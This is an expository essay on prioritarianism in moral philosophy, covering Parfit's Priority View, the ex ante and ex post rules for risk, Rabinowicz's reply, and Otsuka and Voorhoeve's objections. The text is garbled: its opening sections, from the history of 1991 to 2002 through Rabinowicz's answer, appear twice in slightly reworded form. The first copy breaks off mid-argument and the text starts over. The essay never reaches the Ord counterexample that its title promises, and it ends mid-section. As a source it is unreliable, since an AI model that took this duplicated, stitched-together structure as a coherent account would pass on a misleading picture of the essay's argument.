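# Toby Ord's "A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism"

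## Prioritarianism and its rules for risky choices, 1991 to 2002

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more morally the worse off its recipient is. In *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism* (2015), Toby Ord argued that when an act's results depend on chance, the view sometimes recommends an option that lowers both total well-being and each person's expected well-being while making people more unequal. This is awkward for supporters who hold that prioritarianism captures our intuitions about unequal distributions better than its rivals do.

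### Parfit's Priority View

Most of the philosophical debate about prioritarianism starts from Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the text of a lecture he gave at the University of Kansas in November 1991. A few philosophers and economists had discussed the idea earlier under other names, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), this lecture set off the intensive debate.

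Parfit began with a case from Thomas Nagel, to which he added figures. A parent has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel stipulated that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other would from the city, but held that it was more urgent to help the child who was worse off.

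| | Healthy child | Child with the handicap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

Utilitarians, who care only about the sum of well-being, would move to the suburb. Nagel called choosing the city an egalitarian decision, and Parfit asked what made it egalitarian.

Much of the later dispute depends on how to read the figures. Parfit assumed that each unit is a roughly equal benefit, whoever receives it, so a person who rises from 99 to 100 gains about as much as a person who rises from 9 to 10. The units measure how well off people are, which for Parfit could include health, education and length of life as well as happiness. They cannot stand for resources such as money, because the same amount of money usually does more for the poor than for the rich.

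One reason to choose the city is that inequality is bad in itself, and the gap between the children is ten units there but sixteen in the suburb. Parfit called people who reason this way Telic Egalitarians. Nearly all of them also think it good for people to be better off, so they weigh equality against the total. Parfit raised the levelling down objection against them. Suppose a misfortune brings the better off down to everyone else's level. Nobody gains, but if inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be in one way a change for the better. By the same reasoning, it would be in one way better to make the sighted blind, even if this did nothing for people who were already blind.

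The objection is that blinding the sighted would not be good in any respect. Egalitarians can answer that nobody should do it because the lost sight far outweighs the gain in equality, but this misses the point because it still counts that gain as good. Larry Temkin, an egalitarian, accepted that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. Parfit thought the objection had great force but did not think it decisive.

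Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, supports a preference for the city without appealing to the gap between the children: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." The unit that the child with the handicap gains in the city has extra weight because this child is at 9, and it would have the same weight if the healthy sibling did not exist. Parfit compared this to the way people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived further down.

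The view appealed to people with egalitarian sympathies. It avoids the levelling down objection because it treats a loss to the better off as simply a loss, yet it often has the same practical implications as egalitarianism. Resources usually bring larger benefits when they go to people who have less, and on the Priority View each unit of those benefits also matters more. Borrowing a phrase of Nagel's, Parfit credited the view with "a built-in bias towards equality".

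Another of Parfit's cases also helped to recommend the Priority View. Imagine that nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic and that the two halves of humanity don't know about each other. Half the people have a well-being level of 100 and half have 200, but everyone could instead have 140. Many of us would call the equal world better, although its average is ten units lower. An egalitarian who objects to inequality only as a form of wrongdoing cannot agree, since nobody has wronged anybody. A prioritarian can agree, by holding that the 40 units the worse-off half would gain count for more than the 60 the better-off half would lose. Someone who adopted the Priority View because of this case wanted egalitarian verdicts without the egalitarian premise, and so ought to be more troubled than anyone by a case in which the view favours more inequality and less well-being.

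### The formula

Parfit did not fix how much priority the worse off should get. That was a matter for judgement. Later writers gave the view a standard form, in which the value of an outcome is a sum over the people in it:

value of an outcome = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_N)

Here w₁ is the first person's lifetime well-being, w₂ the second person's, and so on up to N people. The priority function f is strictly increasing, so more well-being always adds value, and strictly concave, so each extra unit of well-being adds less value the better off the person already is. Utilitarianism uses the same sum without f.

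The square root is a convenient example. Parfit stipulated that a rise from 9 to 10 and a rise from 99 to 100 are equal benefits. The first lifts the square root from 3 to about 3.16, and the second lifts it from about 9.95 to 10. The gain at the lower level therefore adds about 0.16 to the value of the outcome, while the gain at the higher level adds only about 0.05, less than a third as much.

Prioritarianism is a family of views, one for each choice of f, and these views can rank the same options differently. In the case of Nagel's parent, the square root favours the suburb, which scores 5 + 3 = 8 against about 7.63 for the city. Favouring the city requires a function that bends more sharply, such as −1/w, and even then the margin is narrow (−0.150 against −0.151).

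Every member of the family satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, the principle that moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one makes the outcome better if it narrows the gap between them and affects nobody else. Every member also satisfies separability, the principle that the ranking of outcomes does not depend on the well-being of people whom the choice does not affect. Separability formalizes the altitude analogy. Utilitarians accept separability but reject Pigou-Dalton, since a transfer leaves total well-being unchanged.

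Another theorem described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how close prioritarianism is to egalitarianism. Prioritarians attach no value to equality as such, but for any f, their ranking of outcomes matches the ranking given by total well-being minus some measure of inequality. A prioritarian comparing outcomes without risk will therefore never prefer one that has both a smaller total and, on the matching measure, more inequality, so Ord's result depends on chance.

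### Where to apply the extra weight

In Parfit's lecture, we know how well off everyone would be in each outcome. Usually we don't, so we choose between prospects. A prospect assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and each state has a probability. To find a person's expected well-being under a prospect, we multiply their well-being in each state by that state's probability and add the results. An even chance of a well-being of 80 or 20 gives an expected well-being of 50.

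Much of the literature assumes Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives that person higher expected well-being. On this assumption, an even chance of 80 or 20 units of well-being is just as good for you as 50 for certain. But perhaps a chance of losing 30 units should matter more to a person than an equal chance of gaining 30, even when the units measure well-being and not money.

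Given the hypothesis, a prioritarian must still decide where in the calculation to apply f. Johan Gustafsson sets out the two standard answers in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (2021). Here p(s) is the probability of state s, wᵢ(s) is the well-being of person i in that state, and Σ is a sum over the relevant states or people.

Ex post prioritarianism: value = Σₛ p(s) × [ Σᵢ f(wᵢ(s)) ]

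Ex ante prioritarianism: value = Σᵢ f( Σₛ p(s) × wᵢ(s) )

The ex post rule applies f to the well-being that people end up with, then averages the prioritarian values of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The ex ante rule applies f to each person's expected well-being, which gives extra weight to people whose expectations are low. The two rules agree when the outcome is certain.

### The conflict

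The choice between these rules matters because none of them gives prioritarians everything they want. This is due to a conflict between two principles that look very hard to deny.

Ex ante Pareto is the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better in expectation for everyone. The idea is that if each person has reason to favour a prospect for their own good, there is no one on whose behalf to object. State dominance is the principle that a prospect is better if it has the better outcome in every state. If one option will turn out better whether a coin lands heads or tails, you can judge it better without knowing how the coin lands.

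A variant of a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy involves two people, Carlie and Dave. A gamble on a fair coin puts one of them at 80 and the other at 20. The alternative puts both at 49 for certain.

| | Gamble, heads | Gamble, tails | Gamble, expectation | Sure option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 80 | 20 | 50 | 49 |
| Dave | 20 | 80 | 50 | 49 |
| Sum of square roots | 13.4 | 13.4 | | 14 |

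If the coin lands heads, the gamble's outcome is 80 and 20, whose square roots add up to about 13.4. The square roots for the sure option add up to 7 + 7 = 14, so a prioritarian who uses the square root must judge its outcome better. If the coin lands tails, Carlie and Dave swap places and the totals stay the same. The sure option therefore has the better outcome in each state, and state dominance implies that it is the better prospect. But Carlie and Dave each expect 50 from the gamble and 49 from the sure option, so ex ante Pareto implies the contradictory conclusion that the gamble is better.

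This derivation uses only the prioritarian ranking of final outcomes, so no rule for prospects that respects that ranking can satisfy both ex ante Pareto and state dominance. Of the two standard rules, the ex post rule ranks the sure option above the gamble, by 14 to 13.4, which violates ex ante Pareto. The ex ante rule ranks the gamble higher, at about 14.14 (twice the square root of 50), which violates state dominance.

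The conflict does not depend much on the particular numbers. With the square root, the sure option has the better outcome in both states whenever it gives each person more than 45, so a prioritarian who respects state dominance would give up almost a tenth of each person's expectation to avoid the gamble. The acceptable sacrifice is smaller if the function is closer to a straight line, but every strictly concave f allows some. Utilitarians avoid the conflict because they rank a total of 100 above a total of 98 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so for them both principles favour the gamble. Egalitarians who accept Pigou-Dalton face the same conflict as prioritarians, because they too care how well-being is distributed in the final outcome.

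### Rabinowicz's answer

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, given Bernoulli's hypothesis, anyone who ranks prospects by expected moral value and accepts ex ante Pareto must rank outcomes by the unweighted sum of well-being. John Broome reformulated the result in 1991, and he and Karsten Jensen concluded that the Priority View was not a plausible competitor to utilitarianism.

Part of their case concerned measurement. Declaring the numbers f(w) to be the true measure of well-being turns the prioritarian sum into an ordinary utilitarian sum. The natural reply is that a measure of well-being must be defensible independently of any moral theory. Parfit's stipulation gives this reply some support. If the step from 9 to 10 is the same benefit as the step from 99 to 100, then a scale that makes the first step three times as large misdescribes the benefits, and the extra weight must come from morality.

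Another way to avoid the conflict is to drop Bernoulli's hypothesis. Suppose an option's value for Carlie is the expected square root of her well-being. Then the gamble is worth about 6.7 to her and the sure option 7, and the same holds for Dave. Both are better off avoiding the gamble, so the conflict disappears. But unless the caution appropriate to a person's own risks matches the moral priority function, the ex post rule still violates ex ante Pareto in other cases.

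In *Prioritarianism for Prospects* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz advised prioritarians to keep Bernoulli's hypothesis and give up the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for everyone. He had argued for the same position a year earlier in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty* (Rabinowicz, 2001), where he held that the principle fails only for uncertain prospects and still applies to final outcomes.

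Rabinowicz's reason was that the weights in f are moral weights and have no place in prudence. Compared with the sure 49, the gamble gives Carlie an even chance of gaining 31 or losing 29, so taking it is prudent. A moral evaluation gives the possible loss more weight because it would leave her at 20. If f is the square root, the loss subtracts about 2.5, while the gain adds only about 1.9. A prospect can therefore be morally better but prudentially worse for everyone it affects. Rabinowicz acknowledged that this sharply separates prudence from morality, and that this may seem surprising in a view that, like utilitarianism, is concerned only with people's well-being.

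In the case of Carlie and Dave the wedge looks tolerable, and I suspect that equality is doing much of the persuading.

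## Prioritarianism and its rules for risky choices, 1991 to 2002

Prioritarianism is the view in moral philosophy that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. In *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism* (2015), Toby Ord argued that when the results of an act depend on chance, the view sometimes recommends an option that lowers total well-being, lowers everyone's expected well-being and increases inequality. This is awkward for supporters who hold that the view fits our intuitions about unequal distributions better than its rivals do.

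### Parfit's Priority View

Most of the philosophical debate about prioritarianism starts from Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the text of a lecture he gave at the University of Kansas in November 1991. A few philosophers and economists had discussed the idea earlier under other names, but the lecture set off the intensive argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025).

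Parfit began with a case from Thomas Nagel, to which he added figures. A parent has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel stipulated that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other child would from the city, but he held that helping the worse-off child was still more urgent.

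| | Healthy child | Child with the handicap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

Utilitarians, who care only about the sum of well-being, would move to the suburb. Nagel called choosing the city an egalitarian decision, and Parfit asked what made it egalitarian.

Much of the later dispute depends on how to read the figures. Parfit assumed that each unit is a roughly equal benefit, whoever receives it, so a person who rises from 99 to 100 gains about as much as a person who rises from 9 to 10. The units measure how well off people are, a notion Parfit left broad enough to include health, education and length of life as well as happiness. They cannot stand for resources such as money, because the same sum usually benefits the poor more than the rich.

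One reason to choose the city is that inequality is bad in itself, and the gap between the children is ten units there but sixteen in the suburb. Parfit called people who reason this way Telic Egalitarians. Nearly all of them also think it is good for people to be better off, so they weigh equality against the total. Parfit raised what he called the levelling down objection to their view. If a misfortune brought the better off down to everyone else's level, nobody would gain, but the inequality would disappear. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be in one way a change for the better. By the same reasoning, it would be in one way better to make the sighted blind, even if this did nothing for people who were already blind.

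The objection is that blinding the sighted would not be good in any way, even though it would make people more equal. Saying that the lost sight far outweighs the gain in equality, so nobody should do it, does not answer this objection. Larry Temkin, an egalitarian, accepted that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

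His alternative, the Priority View, supports a preference for the city without appealing to the gap between the children: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." The unit that the child with the handicap gains in the city has extra weight because this child is at 9, and would have the same weight if the healthy sibling did not exist. Parfit compared this to breathing at altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe than people lower down, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them.

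The view appealed to people with egalitarian sympathies because it avoids the levelling down objection but often leads to the same practical conclusions as egalitarianism. It avoids the objection because prioritarians regard a loss to the better off as simply a loss. It often agrees with egalitarianism in practice because resources usually bring larger benefits to people who have less, and on the Priority View each unit of benefit to them also matters more. Parfit, borrowing a phrase from Nagel, said the view has "a built-in bias towards equality".

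Another of Parfit's cases also supported the Priority View. In it, nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, and the two halves of humanity know nothing of each other. Either half the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 200, or everyone has 140. Many people would call the equal world better, although its average is ten units lower. An egalitarian who objects to inequality only as a form of wrongdoing cannot agree, since nobody has wronged anybody. A prioritarian can agree by holding that the 40 units the worse-off half would gain count for more than the 60 the better-off half would lose. Someone who adopted the Priority View for this reason wanted egalitarian verdicts without the egalitarian premise, and should be the most troubled by a case in which the view favours more inequality and less well-being.

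### The formula

Parfit did not fix how much priority the worse off should get. That was a matter for judgement. Later writers gave the view a standard form, in which the value of an outcome is a sum over the people in it:

value of an outcome = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_N)

Here w₁ is the first person's lifetime well-being, w₂ is the second person's, and so on up to N people. The priority function f is strictly increasing, so more well-being always adds value, and strictly concave, so each extra unit of well-being adds less value the better off the person already is. Utilitarians use the same sum without f.

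The square root is a convenient example. Parfit treated a rise from 9 to 10 and a rise from 99 to 100 as equal benefits. The first raises the square root from 3 to about 3.16, and the second raises it from about 9.95 to 10. The gain at the lower level therefore adds about 0.16 to the value of the outcome, while the gain at the higher level adds only about 0.05, less than a third as much.

Prioritarianism is a family of views, one for each choice of f, and these views can rank the same options differently. In the case of Nagel's parent, the square root favours the suburb, which scores 5 + 3 = 8 against about 7.63 for the city. Only a function that bends more sharply favours the city, and −1/w, for example, does so narrowly (−0.150 against −0.151).

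Every member of the family satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, according to which an outcome improves when a fixed amount of well-being moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, provided the gap between them shrinks and nobody else gains or loses. They also satisfy separability, the principle that the well-being of people whom a choice does not affect has no bearing on the ranking. Separability formalizes the altitude analogy. Utilitarians accept separability too but reject Pigou-Dalton, because a transfer does not change total well-being.

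The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that shows how close prioritarianism is to egalitarianism. For any choice of f, total well-being minus some measure of inequality gives the same ranking of outcomes as prioritarianism, although prioritarians attach no value to equality as such. When no risk is involved, a prioritarian will therefore never prefer an outcome with both a smaller total and more inequality on that measure, so Ord's result depends on chance.

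### Where to apply the extra weight

Parfit assumed full knowledge of how well off everyone would be in each outcome. People rarely have this knowledge when they act, so they choose between prospects. A prospect assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and each state has a probability. A person's expected well-being under a prospect is the average of their well-being across the states, weighted by probability. For example, a person with an even chance of a well-being of 80 or 20 has an expected well-being of 50.

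Much of the literature assumes Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it gives that person higher expected well-being. On this assumption, an even chance of 80 or 20 units of well-being is just as good for a person as 50 for certain. The hypothesis is open to doubt, because perhaps a chance of losing 30 units should weigh more with a person than an equal chance of gaining 30, even when the units measure well-being and not money.

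Given the hypothesis, a prioritarian must still decide when to apply f in the calculation. Johan Gustafsson's *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (2021) sets out the two standard answers. In what follows, p(s) is the probability of state s, wᵢ(s) is person i's well-being in that state, and Σ is a sum over the relevant states or people.

Ex post prioritarianism: value = Σₛ p(s) × [ Σᵢ f(wᵢ(s)) ]

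Ex ante prioritarianism: value = Σᵢ f( Σₛ p(s) × wᵢ(s) )

The ex post rule applies f to the well-being that people end up with, then averages the prioritarian values of the possible final outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The ex ante rule applies f to each person's expected well-being, giving extra weight to people whose expectations are low. The two rules agree when chance plays no part.

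### The conflict

The choice between these rules matters because none of them gives prioritarians everything they want. This is because two principles that look very hard to deny conflict with each other.

Ex ante Pareto is the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better in expectation for everyone. The rationale is that if each person has reason to favour a prospect for their own good, there is nobody on whose behalf to object. State dominance is the principle that a prospect is better if it has the better outcome in every state. Someone who knows that an option will turn out better in every state hardly needs to know which state is actual to prefer it.

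A variant of a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy involves two people, Carlie and Dave. A gamble on a fair coin puts one of them at 80 and the other at 20. The alternative puts both at 49 for certain.

| | Gamble, heads | Gamble, tails | Gamble, expectation | Sure option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 80 | 20 | 50 | 49 |
| Dave | 20 | 80 | 50 | 49 |
| Sum of square roots | 13.4 | 13.4 | | 14 |

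If the coin lands heads, the gamble gives one person 80 and the other 20, and the square roots add up to about 13.4. The sure option gives each person 49, and the square roots add up to 14, so a prioritarian who uses the square root must call its outcome better. Tails only swaps Carlie and Dave, so the totals are the same. The sure option therefore has the better outcome in each state, and by state dominance it is the better prospect. But Carlie and Dave each expect 50 from the gamble and 49 from the sure option, so by ex ante Pareto the gamble is better, which contradicts the ranking by state dominance.

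This derivation uses only the prioritarian ranking of final outcomes, so no rule for prospects that respects that ranking can satisfy both ex ante Pareto and state dominance. The ex post rule ranks the sure option above the gamble, by 14 to 13.4, and so violates ex ante Pareto. The ex ante rule ranks the gamble higher, because twice the square root of 50 is about 14.14, and so violates state dominance.

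The exact numbers do not matter much either. With the square root, the sure option has the better outcome in both states at any level above 45, so a prioritarian who respects state dominance would give up almost a tenth of each person's expectation to avoid the gamble. The acceptable sacrifice is smaller when the function is closer to a straight line, but every strictly concave f allows some. Utilitarians avoid the conflict because they rank the outcomes the other way. The gamble gives a total of 100 rather than 98 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so both principles favour it. Egalitarians who accept Pigou-Dalton face the same conflict as prioritarians, because it arises from caring about the distribution of well-being in the final outcome.

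### Rabinowicz's answer

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem implies that, given Bernoulli's hypothesis, anyone who ranks prospects by expected moral value and accepts ex ante Pareto must rank outcomes by the plain sum of well-being. John Broome reformulated the theorem in 1991, and both he and Karsten Jensen argued that the Priority View was not a plausible competitor to utilitarianism.

Part of Broome's case concerned measurement. If we take the numbers f(w) as the true measure of well-being, the prioritarian sum becomes an ordinary utilitarian sum. The natural reply is that a measure of well-being has to be defensible independently of any moral theory. If, as Parfit's assumption about units implies, the step from 9 to 10 is the same benefit as the step from 99 to 100, then a scale that makes the first step three times as large misdescribes the benefits, and the extra weight must come from morality.

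Another way to resolve the conflict is to drop Bernoulli's hypothesis. Suppose that the expected square root of Carlie's well-being measures how good an option is for her under risk. The gamble is then worth about 6.7 to her and the sure option 7, and the same holds for Dave. Each does better to avoid the gamble, so the conflict disappears. But unless the risk aversion appropriate for a person's own well-being matches the moral priority function, the ex post rule still violates ex ante Pareto in other cases.

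In *Prioritarianism for Prospects* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz advised prioritarians to keep Bernoulli's hypothesis and give up the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for everyone. He had already defended this position in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty* (2001), where he allowed the principle to fail only for uncertain prospects, not for final outcomes.

Rabinowicz's reason was that the priority weights are moral weights and have no place in prudence. Compared with the sure 49, the gamble gives Carlie an even chance of gaining 31 or losing 29, so it is prudent for her to take it. A moral evaluation gives the possible loss more weight, because it would leave her at 20. If moral value is measured by the square root of well-being, the loss subtracts about 2.5, while the gain adds only about 1.9. So a prospect can be morally better but prudentially worse for everyone it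 affects. Rabinowicz granted that this sharply separates prudence from morality, and that readers might find this surprising in a view that shares utilitarianism's concern with how well people's lives go.

In the case of Carlie and Dave, the gap looks tolerable, at least partly because the sure option also leaves them equal. That reason disappears if Carlie is the only person involved. The ex post rule still ranks 49 for certain above an even chance of 80 or 20, by 7 to 6.7, although the gamble gives her a higher expectation, 50. Gustafsson proves that the same thing happens with every strictly concave f. Because f flattens as it rises, there is always some loss that subtracts more value than a slightly larger gain would add. A fair coin toss between the two raises the person's expectation but lowers the ex post score.

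## Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection and Parfit's reply, 2009 to 2018

Rabinowicz accepted that prioritarian morality can count against a gamble that is prudent for the only person who faces it. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, treated this as a reason to reject prioritarianism.

Their example is a young adult who will soon develop one of two impairments, with equal probability. The slight one would make it hard for her to walk more than two kilometres. The very severe one would keep her in bed unless other people helped her sit up or moved her about in a wheelchair. She must take one of two treatments before anyone knows which impairment she will have, and each treatment works on only one impairment. One would reduce the very severe impairment so that she could sit up on her own all day, and the other would cure the slight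 impairment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cited surveys in which people who imagined themselves in this position were typically indifferent between the treatments, and took this as evidence that the treatments offer the same expected well-being. They concluded that a stranger choosing on her behalf could reasonably be indifferent too.

When half the people in a group will have each impairment and everyone must get the same treatment, respondents instead preferred to help those with the very severe impairment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agreed, as do prioritarians. But prioritarians must also prefer to treat the very severe impairment in the case of the young adult on her own, because giving even slightly more weight to the worse outcome breaks the tie between the two treatments.

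### The one-child case

In their 2018 chapter *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve adapted the case of Nagel's parent. In their version, the parent has one child, Cathy, who is healthy but has an even chance of developing a serious disability. The family must move to the city or the suburb before anyone knows whether she will develop it, and cannot move again.

| | Cathy stays healthy | Cathy becomes disabled | Expected well-being | Expected square root |
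|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 49.5 | 7.00 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 50 | 6.92 |

The suburb gives Cathy higher expected well-being, and the choice affects nobody else's. An ex post prioritarian who values well-being by its square root must still choose the city, because the nine units Cathy would gain there if disabled count for more than the ten she would lose if healthy.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve assume Bernoulli's hypothesis, with a scale of well-being based on what someone who cared only about Cathy's interests would prefer for her after calm, informed deliberation. The scale already reflects any caution about risk that is reasonable for her own sake, so such caution can't show that the city is better for her. The remaining reason to choose the city is a moral one, and it goes against her interests as they stand when the parent decides.

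### Two complaints

One complaint is that ex post prioritarians override a good prudential justification. If Cathy becomes disabled and asks why the family lives in the suburb, her parent can say that it was the best choice for her, given what anyone knew at the time. A parent with two children, one healthy and one disabled, can't say this to the disabled child, because that child never stood to gain from living there. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this justification makes choosing the suburb at least permissible in Cathy's case, provided we set aside how well off other people are.

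Their other complaint is that ex post prioritarians treat trade-offs within one life like trade-offs between lives. This can trouble even someone who thinks the parent should be cautious on Cathy's behalf. Suppose two children, Denise and Edmund, would each have 60 in the city. In the suburb, two outcomes are equally likely. Either one child rises to slightly more than 70 or one child falls to 50, and in each case the other child stays at 60. In one version, Denise is the child who might gain and also the child who might lose. In the other, Denise might gain and Edmund might lose.

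With the square root, an ex post prioritarian moves to the suburb once the possible gain exceeds the possible loss by about 0.9 units, and this threshold is the same in both versions. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the threshold should be higher when Edmund bears the risk. In their view, a gain only just large enough to justify exposing Denise to a loss cannot justify exposing Edmund to the same loss for her benefit.

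Otsuka and Voorhoeve present this as the reverse of John Rawls's objection to utilitarianism. Rawls argued that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons by applying a rule of choice suited to one person to a whole society. According to Otsuka and Voorhoeve, prioritarians apply a rule suited to many people with conflicting interests to a single person, and so ignore the unity of the individual.

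The 2009 paper did not distinguish the two complaints. Otsuka did so in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (2012), crediting Gabriel Wollner's doctoral thesis with showing that one can apply without the other. A risky option can be in the expected interest of each of two people even though one is sure to end up better off at the other's expense. Both then have a prudential justification for the option, but the one who loses also has a competing claim against it. Parfit built his reply around a case of this kind.

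### Parfit's Tom and Ted

In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) imagined a choice between two acts, X and Y, that affect two strangers, Tom and Ted. X raises anyone who is very badly off from 10 to 20, and Y raises anyone who is very well off from 80 to 91. We cannot ask Tom or Ted what they prefer. In Case Two, one of them is badly off and the other is well off, but we don't know which. In Case Three, they are either both badly off or both well off. All the possibilities are equally likely.

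| | Case Two, either state | Case Three, both badly off | Case Three, both well off | Expectation for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 and 80 | 20 and 20 | 80 and 80 | 50 |
| Y | 10 and 91 | 10 and 10 | 91 and 91 | 50.5 |

In both cases, Y is better in expectation for Tom and for Ted. A utilitarian might say that it cannot be right to do what is worse in expectation for everyone we could affect. This is ex ante Pareto restated as a principle about action.

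Parfit rejected this principle because of Case Two. If we knew that Tom was the one at 10, most of us would give him ten units rather than give Ted eleven. Parfit saw no reason to change our minds merely because we don't know who is badly off. He thought the principle looks compelling because it resembles another one, that it cannot be right to do what would actually be worse for everyone. But Y does not benefit everyone in Case Two, since it is certain to be worse for the person at 10.

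He added that the principle has a built-in bias towards utilitarianism. It is based only on what would be rational for self-interested people facing these chances, which leaves no room for egalitarian or prioritarian reasons.

I find this persuasive for Case Two but not for Case Three. If Tom and Ted turn out to be well off, Y is actually better for both of them and nobody loses. A prioritarian can still prefer X because benefits at 10 matter more than benefits at 80, but that is the claim in dispute, and appealing to our ignorance of names no longer helps.

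Parfit therefore gave egalitarians a reason of their own to choose X in Case Three. Tom and Ted are equal to each other whatever we do, but they may be better or worse off than other people. Suppose that most other people are at 50. If we do X, Tom and Ted end up 30 units below or 30 units above most people. If we do Y, they end up 40 units below or 41 above. X produces less inequality in either state, and Parfit thought most egalitarians would find this more important than the half unit of expected well-being that Y would add. The same holds if Tom is the only person we can affect, which makes his situation like Cathy's.

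Otsuka and Voorhoeve had asked readers to ignore such comparisons. Parfit reported that Otsuka told him that without this restriction, they might not disagree with prioritarians about what to do, only about why. Voorhoeve defended the restriction by comparing it to Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies, which leaves out air resistance to isolate gravity. If the extra weight for the worse off disappears once we set inequality aside, then inequality was its source.

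Parfit accepted this test. He imagined one hell in which fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony, and another in which a billion people each suffer for one minute. The second contains slightly more suffering in total, but the first seems clearly worse. Neither hell contains inequality, so Parfit concluded that only prioritarians could explain the difference. This conclusion seems hasty, since anyone who compares average suffering would also call the first hell worse. The example also involves no risk, so it is little help in deciding whether Cathy's parent should choose the city.

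Parfit's more direct challenge concerned Tom's complaint. Suppose we do Y in Case Two and Tom turns out to be the one at 10. Otsuka thinks Tom can object, even though Y gave him the higher expectation. But Tom's chances would be exactly the same if Ted did not exist, and Parfit asked why the complaint should lose its force in that case. The answer has to be that in Case Two someone else received a benefit that competed with Tom's. Whether one accepts this depends on whether one thinks claims are comparative.

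### The hybrid view

Parfit also tried to accommodate the complaint about trade-offs between lives. He proposed that prioritarians give extra weight both to people who end up badly off and to people whose expected well-being is low.

Parfit had an independent reason for caring about expectations. Suppose that two patients will die at 40, and we can cure only one of them, who will then live to 80. The final outcome is equally good whomever we cure, so an ex post prioritarian has no reason to toss a coin. Parfit thought we should. If we just pick one patient, the other can expect to live only to 40, whereas a coin toss gives each a life expectancy of 60. The toss therefore shifts twenty expected years from the patient who would otherwise have the better prospects to the one who would have the worse.

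The same reasoning explains why it matters who bears the risk in the suburb. When Denise bears it, she expects slightly more than 60 and Edmund expects 60. When Edmund bears it, Denise expects slightly more than 65 and he expects 55. The total is the same in both cases but less evenly spread in the second, so the second is worse on the part of the view that concerns expectations. Parfit gave this argument using the life expectancies of two patients.

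The hybrid view answers one complaint well. In *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility* (2015), Otsuka conceded that it accounts for the difference between the two kinds of trade-off. He therefore had to defend the stronger claim that in the one-child case we may give no extra weight to the worse outcome. The hybrid view still implies that the parent should choose the city. Parfit did not say how to balance final against expected well-being, but if we use the square root and average the ex post and ex ante scores, the city scores higher, by about 7.02 to 7.00.

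Otsuka also changed who decides. Choosing the suburb might be permissible only because a parent, as a guardian, has a special duty to promote the child's interests. Otsuka therefore replaced the parent with an aunt who manages the firm where the child's parent works and must quickly assign that parent to a new branch. She cares about her only nephew but is not his guardian, and Otsuka argued that she too may simply maximize his expected well-being.

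### Shared and opposite fates

*Equality versus Priority* gives another argument against the hybrid view. Two children each have an even chance of becoming disabled, and the figures for the city and the suburb are the same as Cathy's. In the anticorrelated case, exactly one of them will become disabled, while in the correlated case, either both or neither will.

| | Anticorrelated, either state | Correlated, both healthy | Correlated, both disabled | Expectation for each |
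|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 and 39 | 60 and 60 | 39 and 39 | 49.5 |
| Suburb | 70 and 30 | 70 and 70 | 30 and 30 | 50 |

These cases have the same structure as Parfit's Case Two and Case Three. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would choose the city in the anticorrelated case, because the child who becomes disabled has a stronger claim than the child who stays healthy. They would choose the suburb in the correlated case, where there are no competing claims because the children's interests never conflict.

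Prioritarians cannot distinguish the cases in this way, because they evaluate each child's chances separately and add up the results, and each child's chances are the same in both cases. The ex post rule favours the city in both, by 13.99 to 13.84. The ex ante rule favours the suburb in both, because each child's expectation is 50 there, and so it gives no weight to the claim of the child who will become disabled. A hybrid of the two rules may favour either place, but it must favour the same one by the same amount in both cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the hybrid is better than either rule alone, but they object that it cannot take account of whether one child's good fortune comes with the other's bad fortune.

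The force of the argument depends on how many people we may consider. Parfit could reply that two disabled children at level 30 are worse off than most people, so even an egalitarian has some reason to choose the city in the correlated case. But he could not deny that, if inequality matters in itself, this reason should be stronger in the anticorrelated case, where the gap between the children would be 40 units in the suburb and 21 in the city. Prioritarians have to say that the larger gap in the suburb makes no difference.

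### An egalitarian rule for risk

Otsuka and Voorhoeve's alternative starts from what economists call the equally distributed equivalent of an outcome. This is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the outcome itself. We find this level for each possible outcome of a prospect and then average the levels, weighted by probability.

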